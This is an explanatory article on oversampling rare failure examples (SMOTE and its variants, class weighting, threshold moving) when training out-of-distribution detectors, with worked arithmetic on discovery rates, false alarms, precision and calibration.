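# Oversampling rare failures when training out-of-distribution detectors: effects on discovery and false alarms

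## What the detector does and why it has few failures to learn from

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a second model, or a simple rule, that checks the inputs to a machine-learning model and flags those on which users should not trust the model's answer. The main model, which might classify X-rays or steer a robot arm, learned from a limited set of examples. On inputs unlike those examples, it can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. The detector gives every input a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, the system sets the model's answer aside and uses a slower, safer alternative, such as a human expert.

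Many detectors learn only from ordinary data and flag whatever looks unusual. Others learn from labelled examples of inputs that the model handled well and inputs on which it failed. These detectors need examples of failure, but the validation data (examples that engineers hold back from training to check the model) usually contain very few. Engineers therefore often oversample the failures, adding copies or synthetic variants of them until the two classes are closer in size.

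Whether this helps depends on how many of the real failures the detector then finds and how many sound inputs it flags by mistake. The two usually rise together, and a detector that flags every input finds every failure but is useless. The consequences of each mistake depend on the setting. In the aircraft-design system that Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) present in *SmOOD*, a missed failure gives the designers a wrong performance estimate, while a false alarm triggers an unnecessary and computationally demanding simulation.

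### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in two senses. In one, an input is OOD if it comes from a different source than the training data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input x as OOD if p(x) < ε, where p is the probability density of the ordinary data and ε is a small cut-off. Its example is a cooking recipe given to a model that summarises news articles. This definition does not depend on how well the model handles the recipe.

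The other definition is based on the model's errors. Ben Braiek and colleagues label an input OOD when the model's error on it exceeds the margin they expect from its validation errors. For classifiers, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model's scope as the inputs it classifies correctly and treats all other inputs as the detector's target. The label therefore depends on the model as well as the input, and a different network trained on the same data will have a different set of failures.

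Unfamiliar inputs and inputs the network gets wrong overlap, but neither set contains the other. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a standard set of test images, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would reject four correct answers for each error it caught. The network also misclassified some of the unaltered images, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to flag. Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the known origin of each image, and ran it on 27 datasets with two networks. Even where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the images were familiar ones that had been distorted or deliberately tampered with.

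Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found the same split in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their classifier judged whether a recording was normal with 80.5% accuracy, which fell to 67.5% when they mixed in an equal number of recordings at the wrong sampling rate. A detector that had learned what ordinary recordings look like restored accuracy to 80.7% by rejecting about half of the mixture. Rejecting the recordings on which the classifier was least confident raised accuracy only to 69.3%. On ordinary recordings alone, rejecting by confidence worked better. It removed many of the errors and raised accuracy to 83.8%, compared with 80.8% for the detector. This comparison is slightly uneven because the confidence rule rejected 12% of the ordinary recordings and the detector under 2%. But Bomatter and Gouk also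 checked accuracy across the whole range of scores and found that the detector's unfamiliarity score carried little information about errors on ordinary recordings.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why the confusion persists. Many methods presented as OOD detection measure whether an input makes the model unsure or produces unusual internal values, which doesn't test where the input came from. The definition of in-distribution (ID) can also determine which method wins a comparison. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers, one method did far worse than another when all familiar images counted as ID, but clearly better when only the correctly classified ones did.

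A detector trained on one kind of label may therefore do poorly on the other. The label also determines which examples engineers copy when they oversample. If the label marks unfamiliar inputs, the extra copies will train the detector to better recognize unfamiliarity, but it may still miss the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and rates

Under either definition, a failure is an example labelled as one the detector should flag. The discovery rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of actual failures that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of ID inputs that it flags wrongly. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actual failures. Much of the trouble with rare failures arises because these last two measures have different denominators. The false-alarm rate is a fraction of all ID inputs,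 which are very numerous, while precision is a fraction of the alarms someone has to deal with.

All three depend on the threshold. Lowering it finds more failures and produces more false alarms. Engineers can set it without any examples of failures. A common convention, which Hofmann and colleagues follow, is to place it so that 95% of ordinary validation inputs pass, giving a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Detectors that output a probability often come with a default threshold of 0.5. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends that default only when the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious. When failures are rare, the first condition does not hold, and the second usually doesn't either.

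Researchers use two curves to compare detectors across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the discovery rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the discovery rate, and the area under it is PR-AUC. The guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that a detector with no skill has a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, the share of failures among all inputs. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore worse than chance if half the inputs are failures, but far better than chance if 1% are. Both areas measure how well a detector ranks inputs, but they don't determine where to set the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in systems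 that learn by trial and error, points out that a deployed detector runs at a single threshold, so the false alarms that matter in practice are the ones it raises at that threshold.

A detector is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often failures occur, so about one in five of the inputs it gives a 20% risk should turn out to be failures. A detector can rank inputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every risk.

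Papers differ on which class counts as "positive", which can mislead anyone comparing published figures. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats OOD inputs as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive. In the latter, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" therefore means the share of failures (OOD inputs) missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same phrase means the false-alarm rate at 95% discovery.

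### Why a good detector can still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector meets 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are failures. It has a discovery rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of the 100 failures it finds 90. Of the 9,900 sound inputs it wrongly flags 198. That makes 288 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 31%, are real. In general, with base rate π, discovery rate D and false-alarm rate F:

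precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If the same detector runs on 10,000 inputs of which half are failures, as in a fully oversampled dataset, it finds 4,500 failures and raises 100 false alarms, for a precision of 98%. An engineer who measured precision on this balanced set would expect almost every alarm to be real, but in use more than two in three would be false.

By the same formula, if oversampling raised discovery from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, the detector would find five more failures per 10,000 inputs but also produce 198 more false alarms, and precision would drop to 19%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does.

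*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same problem in real detectors, which watch for attackers taking control of AI agents. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but with attacks at 2% of inputs and a threshold aimed at 80% discovery, its precision was only 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless input in the pool. It was 0.117 when the harmless inputs were all ordinary and 0.039 when they were all difficult. This result qualifies the rule in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) that discovery and false-alarm rates carry over from one pool of inputs to another while precision does not. The two rates carry over only if both pools contain the same sorts of failures and sound inputs.

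### Why failures are scarce

Failures are scarce partly because engineers choose the model with the lowest validation error, which leaves few large errors. In the aircraft study, the neural networks exceeded their error margin on only 1.4% to 5.0% of validation points, depending on the quantity they predicted. Gaussian processes, an older and less accurate method, did so on 5.1% to 41%. A more accurate model therefore gives its detector fewer failures to learn from. Failures are even rarer in the training data. One of the image classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified just 127 of its 50,000 training images.

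Failures are also hard to collect and label. In robotics, someone has to run the robot until it fails, which is slow and can be unsafe, and then go through the recordings by hand (*Guardian*, 2025). According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), robot datasets lean heavily towards successful demonstrations, and researchers often discard failed attempts or give them only a coarse label. Coarse labels are of limited use because a robot that eventually drops a bowl may have done nothing wrong for the first half of the attempt. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its detector only on the part of a failed attempt that comes after the failure begins.

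In some fields, the events that matter most hardly ever happen. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It reports about 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, or roughly three in total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so even these may not be failures of the driving model.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, show why rare events are hard to learn from even in a large dataset. Each training step estimates how to adjust a neural network by averaging a contribution from every example. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute only noise that averages to zero, and that the size of a contribution does not depend on whether the example is rare. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary contributions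 removed, where ρ is the share of rare events. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng warn that training on crashes alone is not enough, because the network also needs examples of near misses, in which the car avoided the crash.

In all these cases the validation data contain some failures of the relevant kind, and oversampling can help to that extent. Copies give the few known failures more weight in training, so the detector cannot reach a low training error by labelling every input sound. Synthetic variants may also cover some of the cases between known failures. But copying raises the ratio of failures to sound inputs without adding any distinct failures, and the number of distinct failures seems to matter in itself. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026)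 reports that detectors using labelled faults outperformed detectors without labels only once a minimum number of faulty examples was available. A fault rate of 1% can mean ten faulty examples or a thousand, depending on the size of the dataset.

Copying failures helps much less with kinds of failure that are missing from the validation data. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) observes that industrial failure logs over-represent faults that are severe, familiar or easy to spot, and often leave out subtle and slowly developing ones. Oversampling such a log strengthens this bias. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs in general, but notes that the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability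 of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard of learnability.

The clearest measurement comes from particle physics. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, trained a classifier to spot equipment faults in short blocks of data from the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Wang inserted eight types of simulated fault into real data, then rotated, mirrored and rescaled these faults to make three synthetic examples for every clean block. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier found 43% of the faulty blocks. Many of the faults it missed were very faint, and even a test that used the exact fault pattern found only 63%. Wang then left one type of fault at a time out of training. Discovery of the omitted types fell to 18%, below the 25% of a simple scan that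 learns from no fault examples. For the most severe loss of signal in one part of the apparatus, discovery fell from 95% to zero.

A different kind of synthetic example did help. When Wang replaced half of the variants with generic disturbances not derived from any known fault, discovery of the missing types rose to 34%, while discovery of the known types fell by three percentage points. Wang cautions that the generic disturbances share broad mechanisms with the eight fault types, such as a local loss of signal or a shift in the energy scale. The gain therefore applies to new patterns of familiar kinds of breakdown, and a fault with an entirely new mechanism could still go unnoticed.

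## How oversampling methods create new failure examples

Oversampling changes only the detector's training data. The engineer first chooses the oversampling ratio, which the imbalanced-ensemble documentation page *ADASYN* defines as the number of rare examples divided by the number of common ones after resampling, so a ratio of 1 means equal numbers of each.

Suppose 30 of 2,000 examples are failures, or 1.5%, which is near the low end of what the aircraft study found. The other 1,970 are ID, so full balance requires 1,940 new failures, about 65 for each real one. More than 98% of the failures in the training set would then be artificial. Even a ratio of 0.5 requires 955 new failures, about 32 for each real one. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) used far fewer when they introduced the best-known method in *SMOTE*. They made at most five synthetic examples per real one and shifted the balance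 further by discarding examples of the common class.

The main oversampling methods can all reach the same total number of failure examples. They differ in which real failures they start from (the seeds), how many new points they generate from each seed, and where they place those points.

### Random duplication

The simplest method draws from the known failures at random, with equal probability and with replacement, and adds an exact copy of each one it draws. In the example, each failure receives about 65 copies on average, but by chance some will get 50 and others 80. Duplication works on any kind of data, including text and categories, because it does no arithmetic on the examples.

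Fernández, García and colleagues (2018), in *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data*, point out that copying only gives the rare examples more weight. In that respect it resembles class weighting, which makes errors on failures count more without adding data. Chawla and colleagues worried that copying would lead to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too exactly and does badly on new ones. They worked with decision trees, which classify inputs by dividing the input space into boxes. Many copies at one point make the tree more likely to draw a very small box around it, and a new failure slightly to one side then falls outside the box. Chawla and colleagues tested this on a mammography dataset with 260 calcifications among 11,183 examples. At the higher levels of oversampling, duplication produced much larger trees than SMOTE did, and these trees recognised fewer calcifications.

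A variation on duplication scatters the copies slightly around each original, which requires numerical data. *Over-sampling*, a user guide for the Python library imbalanced-learn, describes a setting that controls how widely the copies spread.

### SMOTE

SMOTE stands for synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It places each new failure between two real ones. For this, every example has to be a list of numbers, or features, which give it a position in space. The method then works as follows:

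1. Take a known failure, x_i, as the seed.
2. Find the five other failures closest to it in straight-line distance.
3. Choose one of these five at random as the partner, x_j.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and place the new point at

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

If the seed failure is at (2, 1) and its partner is at (4, 2), the difference between them is (2, 1). With λ set to 0.3, SMOTE adds three tenths of that difference, (0.6, 0.3), to the seed, which gives a new point at (2.6, 1.3). SMOTE labels this point a failure because the seed and partner are both failures, without checking whether the main model actually fails there.

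Every failure is a seed for about the same number of new points, 64 or 65 in the example. Since each seed has five possible partners, about 13 points fall on each line between a seed and a partner. All 1,940 synthetic failures therefore lie on at most 150 line segments. Chawla and colleagues argue that this is still better than copying failures, because a decision tree has to draw larger, less specific boxes to include the new points.

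The original paper's text puts the new point on the line between the two failures, but its pseudocode draws a new random number for every feature. Points can then land anywhere in the rectangle that has the two failures at opposite corners. For example, with 0.3 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, the same two failures give (2.6, 1.8), which is off the line. The 2018 review by Fernández and colleagues repeats this pseudocode, while imbalanced-learn documents the version with a single λ.

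The formula doesn't work for categories, because there is no value between "rain" and "snow". A version called SMOTE-NC interpolates the numerical features and gives each categorical feature the most common value among the seed's neighbours. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces something like a double exposure, so for images it is more natural to interpolate between the features that a neural network extracts from them.

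### Six decisions that variants change

Researchers have proposed a great many variants of SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) makes them easier to compare by breaking the procedure into six decisions. It covers 37 methods, including SMOTE itself, and lists which decisions each one changes.

| Decision | SMOTE's choice | Methods that change it |
|---|---|---|
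| Which failures act as seeds | All of them, with equal weight | 24 |
| How many points each seed receives | The same number for every seed | 21 |
| Which partner to pair with the seed | One of its five nearest failures, at random | 22 |
| Where the new point lands | At a random position on the line between them | 13 |
| What to remove afterwards | Nothing | 12 |
| When to generate points | Once, before training | 8 |

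The variants change 2.8 of these decisions on average, and those published since 2018 change 3.6. If a variant that changes the seeds, partners and placement outperforms SMOTE, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Intharah and colleagues also found that only three of the 37 methods generate anything other than tabular data, which limits their use for detectors that work on images or sensor recordings.

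### Borderline-SMOTE

Borderline-SMOTE creates points only from failures near the boundary with ID inputs. Han, Wang and Mao (2005) reason in *Borderline-SMOTE* that a classifier is most likely to get these examples wrong, while those far from the boundary contribute little.

To choose its seeds, the method counts how many of each failure's m nearest neighbours in the whole training set are ID. If fewer than half are, the failure is "safe", and if all of them are, the method treats it as noise. Neither kind becomes a seed. The remaining failures, with at least half but not all of their neighbours ID, are in "danger" and become the seeds. The method then adds new points on the lines between each seed and its nearest fellow failures, as in SMOTE. The safe and noisy failures stay in the training set, and a seed can still be paired with one of them.

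Han and colleagues set m so that about half of the rare examples were in danger, and gave each seed between one and five new points, so 15 seeds would produce at most 75 synthetic failures. The imbalanced-learn version keeps adding points until the classes reach the chosen balance, which would take about 129 points per seed in the example.

The noise rule can reject most of the failures when they are very rare. Suppose the 30 failures are scattered at random among the 1,970 ID inputs, and m is 10. Each failure then has about an 86% chance that all 10 of its nearest neighbours are ID, so the method would reject about 26 of the 30 as noise and build all its synthetic points from the other four. Borderline-SMOTE makes more sense when failures are concentrated in a few regions, because an isolated failure is then more likely to be a labelling error.

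Han and colleagues also propose a second version, which adds points between each seed and its nearest ID neighbour. The points go at most halfway to the neighbour, so they stay closer to the failure. This version changes which neighbour each seed is paired with and where the new points are placed, as well as which seeds are used. It also extends the failure class into the ID region. On an artificial dataset, the second version's best result raised the discovery rate by 22%, compared with 20% for the first. But it improved the F-value, which combines discovery with precision, by only 10.3%, compared with 12.1%. Han and colleagues attribute the lower F-value to the overlap the second version creates between the classes.

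### SVM-SMOTE

SVM-SMOTE also concentrates on the boundary, but finds it by training a classifier. In *Borderline Over-sampling for Imbalanced Data Classification*, Nguyen, Cooper and Kamei (2009) first train a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The boundary's position depends only on certain nearby training examples, called support vectors. The method uses the failures among these as seeds and divides the new points evenly between them.

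The method then counts the ID inputs among each seed's nearest neighbours. If they make up at least half, it interpolates towards another failure, as SMOTE does. If they make up less than half, it extrapolates, which means that it moves away from the partner:

x_new = x_i + ρ(x_i − x_j)

Here ρ is again a random number between 0 and 1. With the seed (2, 1), the partner (4, 2) and ρ = 0.3, the new point is (1.4, 0.7) instead of (2.6, 1.3). The method aims to extend the failure region outwards where few ID inputs are in the way. It also takes a seed's partners in order of distance, whereas SMOTE picks them at random.

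Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with one that used the same kind of seeds but only interpolated, so most of the difference should come from extrapolation. They measured the g-mean, the square root of the product of the accuracies on the two classes. On a dataset of spoken vowels, the method with extrapolation scored 84.3%. Interpolation alone scored 56.5%, much worse than the 79.9% an SVM scored with no oversampling. The vowel data were unusually easy to separate, as none of the rare examples had a common example among its five nearest neighbours. On three other datasets, the two methods were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

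Most detectors will not have data like this. With 30 failures among 1,970 ID inputs, unless the failures form tight groups, a typical failure is likely to have mostly ID neighbours, so SVM-SMOTE would interpolate nearly every time.

### ADASYN

ADASYN, or adaptive synthetic sampling, dates from 2008. According to Intharah and colleagues, it changes only how many synthetic points are generated from each seed. It generates more from failures with many in-distribution neighbours, on the assumption that these are harder to learn.

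For each failure i, let r_i be the share of its nearest neighbours that are ID. If G is the total number of synthetic points, the failure receives

g_i = G × r_i / Σr_k

where the sum runs over all the failures. The code in Apache SystemDS, a data-processing system, sets G = (m_l − m_s)β, where m_l and m_s are the sizes of the larger and smaller classes. Setting β to 1 gives full balance, so G is 1,940 in the example. To see how the allocation works, take three failures with one, three and five ID inputs among their five nearest neighbours. Their values of r are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so if there are 90 points to share out, they receive 10, 30 and 50. A failure with no ID neighbours receives none. The points themselves land on lines between failures, exactly as in SMOTE.

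If all of a failure's neighbours are ID, Borderline-SMOTE therefore excludes it as noise, while ADASYN gives it the largest share of new points. Which is right depends on why the failure is isolated. It could be the only known example of a real weakness in the model or a faulty measurement, and counting neighbours can't distinguish the two. The imbalanced-learn guide warns that ADASYN may focus only on outliers. But if nearly all the failures are isolated, nearly all of them have an r close to 1, so ADASYN gives about the same result as SMOTE.

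### Learned generators

Another group of methods trains a neural network to produce new failures. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each example into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and decoding random values of those numbers gives new examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one producing examples and the other trying to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples in small steps, so it can start from pure noise and end with something resembling the training data. Methods that learn the rare class this way or with a language model made up 21% of the new methods that Intharah and colleagues found from 2021 onwards, compared with 10% in 2016–2020. They can produce curved and complicated patterns that straight lines between examples would miss. But a network trained on only 30 failures may memorise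 them. Training it on the ID inputs too can teach it what inputs look like in general, but it still has only 30 examples of what makes an input a failure.

### When synthetic failures land among sound inputs

Interpolation assumes that the points between two failures are also failures. Suppose two failures lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a cluster of ID inputs around (0, 0). With λ = 0.5, SMOTE places a new point at (0, 0) and labels it a failure, even though the inputs around it are ones the detector should accept. Enough points like this could teach the detector to raise false alarms on the most ordinary inputs.

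Synthetic failures are more likely to land inside the in-distribution (ID) cluster when real failures are few, because SMOTE chooses a seed's five partners from the other failures only by distance. If failures form groups of six or more, all five partners can come from the seed's own group. In a group of three, only two can, and the other three must come from elsewhere. Suppose the only failures are three close to (−3, 0) and three close to (3, 0). About 60% of the synthetic points will then fall on lines between the two groups. If the ID cluster lies between the groups and has a radius of 1, it covers about a third of each line, so roughly one synthetic failure in five will land inside it.

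Bunkhumpornpat (2009) criticises SMOTE for extending the rare class "blindly", without considering the common one, and notes that the two classes are more likely to mix when the rare class is very sparse. Khorshidi and Aickelin (2020), in *A Synthetic Over-sampling method with Minority and Majority classes for imbalance problems*, give the example of a rare class split into two regions, where SMOTE fills the densest part of the common class between them with synthetic rare points. They don't consider a few such points crucial, but warn that points in dense parts of the common class can mislead a classifier.

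Chawla and colleagues had a similar problem with data from a simulation of a can being crushed. The examples of interest were on the part being crushed, but SMOTE could create points beneath the surface, which were not of interest, so they used less oversampling on this dataset. The ROC-AUC was 0.956 when they added one synthetic example for every two real ones, but 0.947 when they added five for every real one. Discarding common examples without using SMOTE gave 0.954. The differences are small, but adding more synthetic data did not consistently improve ranking here.

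Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN do not solve the problem, because they check the neighbours of the seed but not those of the new point. K-means SMOTE avoids many of the long lines by first clustering the data and then interpolating within clusters. Khorshidi and Aickelin's method generates random candidates within the range of the known failures. It deletes a candidate if all its nearest neighbours are ID, and moves it towards the nearest failure if the neighbours are mixed and the closest is ID. The deletion rule would usually remove a point at (0, 0), but where real failures are scattered singly among ID inputs, it would also remove many candidates in places where the model fails.

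### Why interpolation adds no new kind of failure

Even when every synthetic point has the right label, interpolation can only fill in the space between known failures. All the synthetic points lie inside the convex hull of the real failures, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. If a robot arm's known failures all involved loads between 2 and 5 kilograms, SMOTE cannot produce one at 8 kilograms. The limit is even tighter when there are many features. With 30 known failures and 100 features per input, the synthetic points all lie in a subspace of at most 29 dimensions, however many the engineer adds.

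SVM-SMOTE is a partial exception because it can create examples beyond the outermost failures. But each example still lies on a line through two known failures, a seed and its partner, and no further past the seed than the distance between them. The second version of Borderline-SMOTE can also leave the hull, but only toward ID inputs. A failure with a different cause may be in a different part of the space, where there is no seed. Synthetic examples that are not built from known failures, such as Wang's generic disturbances, are more likely to reach it.

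## Theory: how rebalancing changes the detector's decisions

Oversampling raises the failure probabilities the detector learns, even though it adds no new kind of failure, because the chance that an input is a failure depends partly on how common failures are. If the added failures follow the same distribution as the real ones, this change has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and an engineer can calculate it in advance. Synthetic failures that follow a different distribution also distort the detector's scores.

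### How the share of failures enters the prediction

Let π be the base rate, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the densities of failures and of ID inputs at x, which measure how common inputs like x are in each class. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is a failure:

P(failure | x) = πf₁(x) / (πf₁(x) + (1 − π)f₀(x))

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

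odds(x) = π/(1 − π) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

The first factor is the number of failures per ID input. The second, the likelihood ratio, depends only on what the input looks like. When an engineer raises the oversampling ratio to R, the first factor becomes R and the second stays the same. This multiplies every input's odds by the same constant, a = R(1 − π)/π, and so adds log a to every input's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

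With 30 failures and 1,970 ID inputs, full balancing multiplies the odds by 65.7, which adds 4.18 to the log-odds. The detector then predicts a risk of 40% for an input whose true risk is 1%, and 88% for one whose true risk is 10%. An input whose true risk equals the base rate of 1.5% gets a prediction of 50%, so a threshold of 0.5 after full balancing flags the same inputs as a threshold of 1.5% on the original probabilities. At a failure-to-ID ratio of 0.25, the odds are multiplied by 16.4, and the equivalent threshold is 5.7%.

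*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) describes rebalancing as a change of target. The detector learns from a population in which failures are rare, but it is optimized for a hypothetical one in which they make up half of all inputs. Dividing the detector's odds of failure by a, the factor by which rebalancing multiplied them, recovers the original probabilities. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues) derives a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and an example from a stroke trial, the correction generally improved calibration and left the ROC-AUC unchanged.

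Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the scores, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. If engineers set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, the threshold rises by the same constant and the detector flags the same inputs as before. If oversampling improves the discovery rate of such a detector, the gain must come from something other than this constant.

### Why class weighting and threshold moving do the same

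Most detectors that output probabilities learn by minimising log loss. Each training example adds a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability the detector gave the correct label. Including every failure 65 times therefore produces the same total loss as class weighting, which includes each failure once and multiplies its penalty by 65. Random duplication copies some failures more often than others, so it matches class weighting only on average.

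The same constant appears in the solution. Suppose that inputs like x have a true risk p, and that failures have weight a. The detector chooses its prediction q to minimise

−a·p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

The minimum is at q/(1 − q) = a·p/(1 − p), so the weight multiplies the odds by a, just as oversampling does. Discarding ID inputs until the classes reach the same ratio also multiplies the odds by a, but leaves less training data.

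Threshold moving keeps the predictions unchanged and compares the odds with 1/a instead of 1. In the example, an engineer can copy the failures until the classes are balanced, give each failure a weight of 65.7, or train on the original data and flag every input with a predicted risk above 1.5%. All three methods flag the same inputs if the detector estimates the risks correctly. Moving the threshold needs no retraining and keeps the predicted risks meaningful.

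### A worked example

Suppose a detector uses a single score. In-distribution inputs have scores that follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Failures follow N(2,1), so their average score is two standard deviations higher, and the two groups overlap. The base rate is 1.5%. For these distributions the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2x − 2, which gives

log-odds(x) = −4.18 + 2x − 2

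A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the detector flags inputs that score above 3.09. The average failure scores only 2, so the detector misses 86% of failures. Its probabilities are still correct, because sound inputs are so much more common that an input scoring 2 has only a 10% chance of being a failure. If a missed failure were no worse than a false alarm, letting that input pass would be the right decision.

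Full balancing removes the −4.18, and the cut-off falls to 1, halfway between the two averages. A ratio of 0.25 puts it at 1.69. In 10,000 inputs, of which 150 are failures, the results are:

| Oversampling ratio | Score cut-off | Same as flagging a true risk above | Discovery rate | False-alarm rate | Failures found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 (no rebalancing) | 3.09 | 50% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 21 | 10 | 68% |
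| 0.25 | 1.69 | 5.7% | 62% | 4.5% | 93 | 445 | 17% |
| 1 (full balance) | 1.00 | 1.5% | 84% | 15.9% | 126 | 1,563 | 7% |

Someone who saw only the discovery rates might conclude that oversampling had made the detector six times better. But all three rows lie on the same ROC curve. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the discovery rate D and the false-alarm rate F always satisfy

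D = Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(F))

The area under this curve is 0.92 at every ratio. The engineer could have produced any row of the table by moving the original detector's cut-off.

Later gains also bring more false alarms per failure found. Going from a ratio of 0.25 to full balance finds 33 more failures and adds 1,118 false alarms, or about 34 for each extra failure. At the full-balance cut-off, finding the next failure adds about 66 false alarms, which is the multiple a again. By choosing full balance, the engineer implicitly treats one missed failure as being as bad as 66 false alarms because failures are 66 times rarer, regardless of the actual harm of each mistake.

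Xia and Klusowski give a general formula for two normal distributions with averages Δ standard deviations apart. The share of failures missed at a threshold of 0.5 is

Φ(−Δ/2 + (1/Δ) log((1 − π)/π))

before balancing, and Φ(−Δ/2) after it. If a better feature doubled the distance from 2 to 4, the detector would find about 124 of the 150 failures with only 11 false alarms, without any rebalancing. That is nearly as many failures as full balancing finds in the table, with less than a hundredth of the false alarms.

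### What synthetic failures add to the shift

The derivation assumed that the added failures follow the same distribution as the real ones. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, work out what happens when they don't. Suppose the synthetic failures have density g, and their number is w times the size of the original dataset. In Bayes' rule, πf₁(x) becomes πf₁(x) + wg(x), so the log-odds rise by

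δ(x) = log(1 + (w/π) × g(x)/f₁(x)) = log((π + w)/π) + r(x)

The first term on the right is a constant, and a class weight of (π + w)/π would have exactly the same effect. The second is a distortion that varies from input to input:

r(x) = log[(πf₁(x) + wg(x)) / ((π + w)f₁(x))]

The term r(x) is zero everywhere only if g equals f₁. At full balance in the example, more than 98% of the failures are synthetic, so r(x) is close to log(g(x)/f₁(x)) except where synthetic failures are very scarce. Even with the constant subtracted, the detector overestimates the risk where the oversampling method places too many points and underestimates it where the method places too few.

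An engineer can subtract the constant but not the distortion, because calculating r(x) requires the true distribution of failures. Adjusting the final scores may not help either, because any correction based on the score alone will treat two inputs with the same score alike, even if their true risks differ.

Hassanat and colleagues tested this on 386 logistic regression models trained on oversampled data. They gave each model the single offset that worked best on the test data, which is more help than an engineer would have in practice. Even so, 86% remained worse calibrated than a model trained on the original data. Subtracting the calculated constant returned class-weighted models to the original level of calibration. Logistic regression often has the wrong form for real data, but if that alone caused the oversampled models' remaining error, the class-weighted models should have had it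 too.

Hassanat and colleagues conclude that a class weight or a moved threshold provides every benefit of oversampling, and that oversampling's other effects are harmful. The identity is exact, but it assumes a very flexible detector and unlimited data. Thirty failures don't determine f₁, so a detector trained on them has to fill the gaps between them. Training on a slightly wrong distribution could therefore give better predictions than training on 30 isolated points.

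### How closely SMOTE matches the real failures

The size of the distortion depends on where SMOTE places its points. *A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE)* (Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov, 2023) derives an exact formula for their density. The derivation starts with one seed and one partner at a known distance, spreads the partner's probability evenly along the line between them, and then averages over all distances, partners and seeds. Because the lines fan out from the seed, the points are densest near it. With two features, halving the distance to the seed doubles the density for a given partner distance. When the real examples were drawn uniformly from a disc, the density of the SMOTE points was close to the true one, even with only 30 or 50 examples. But the formula does not guarantee a match for other shapes.

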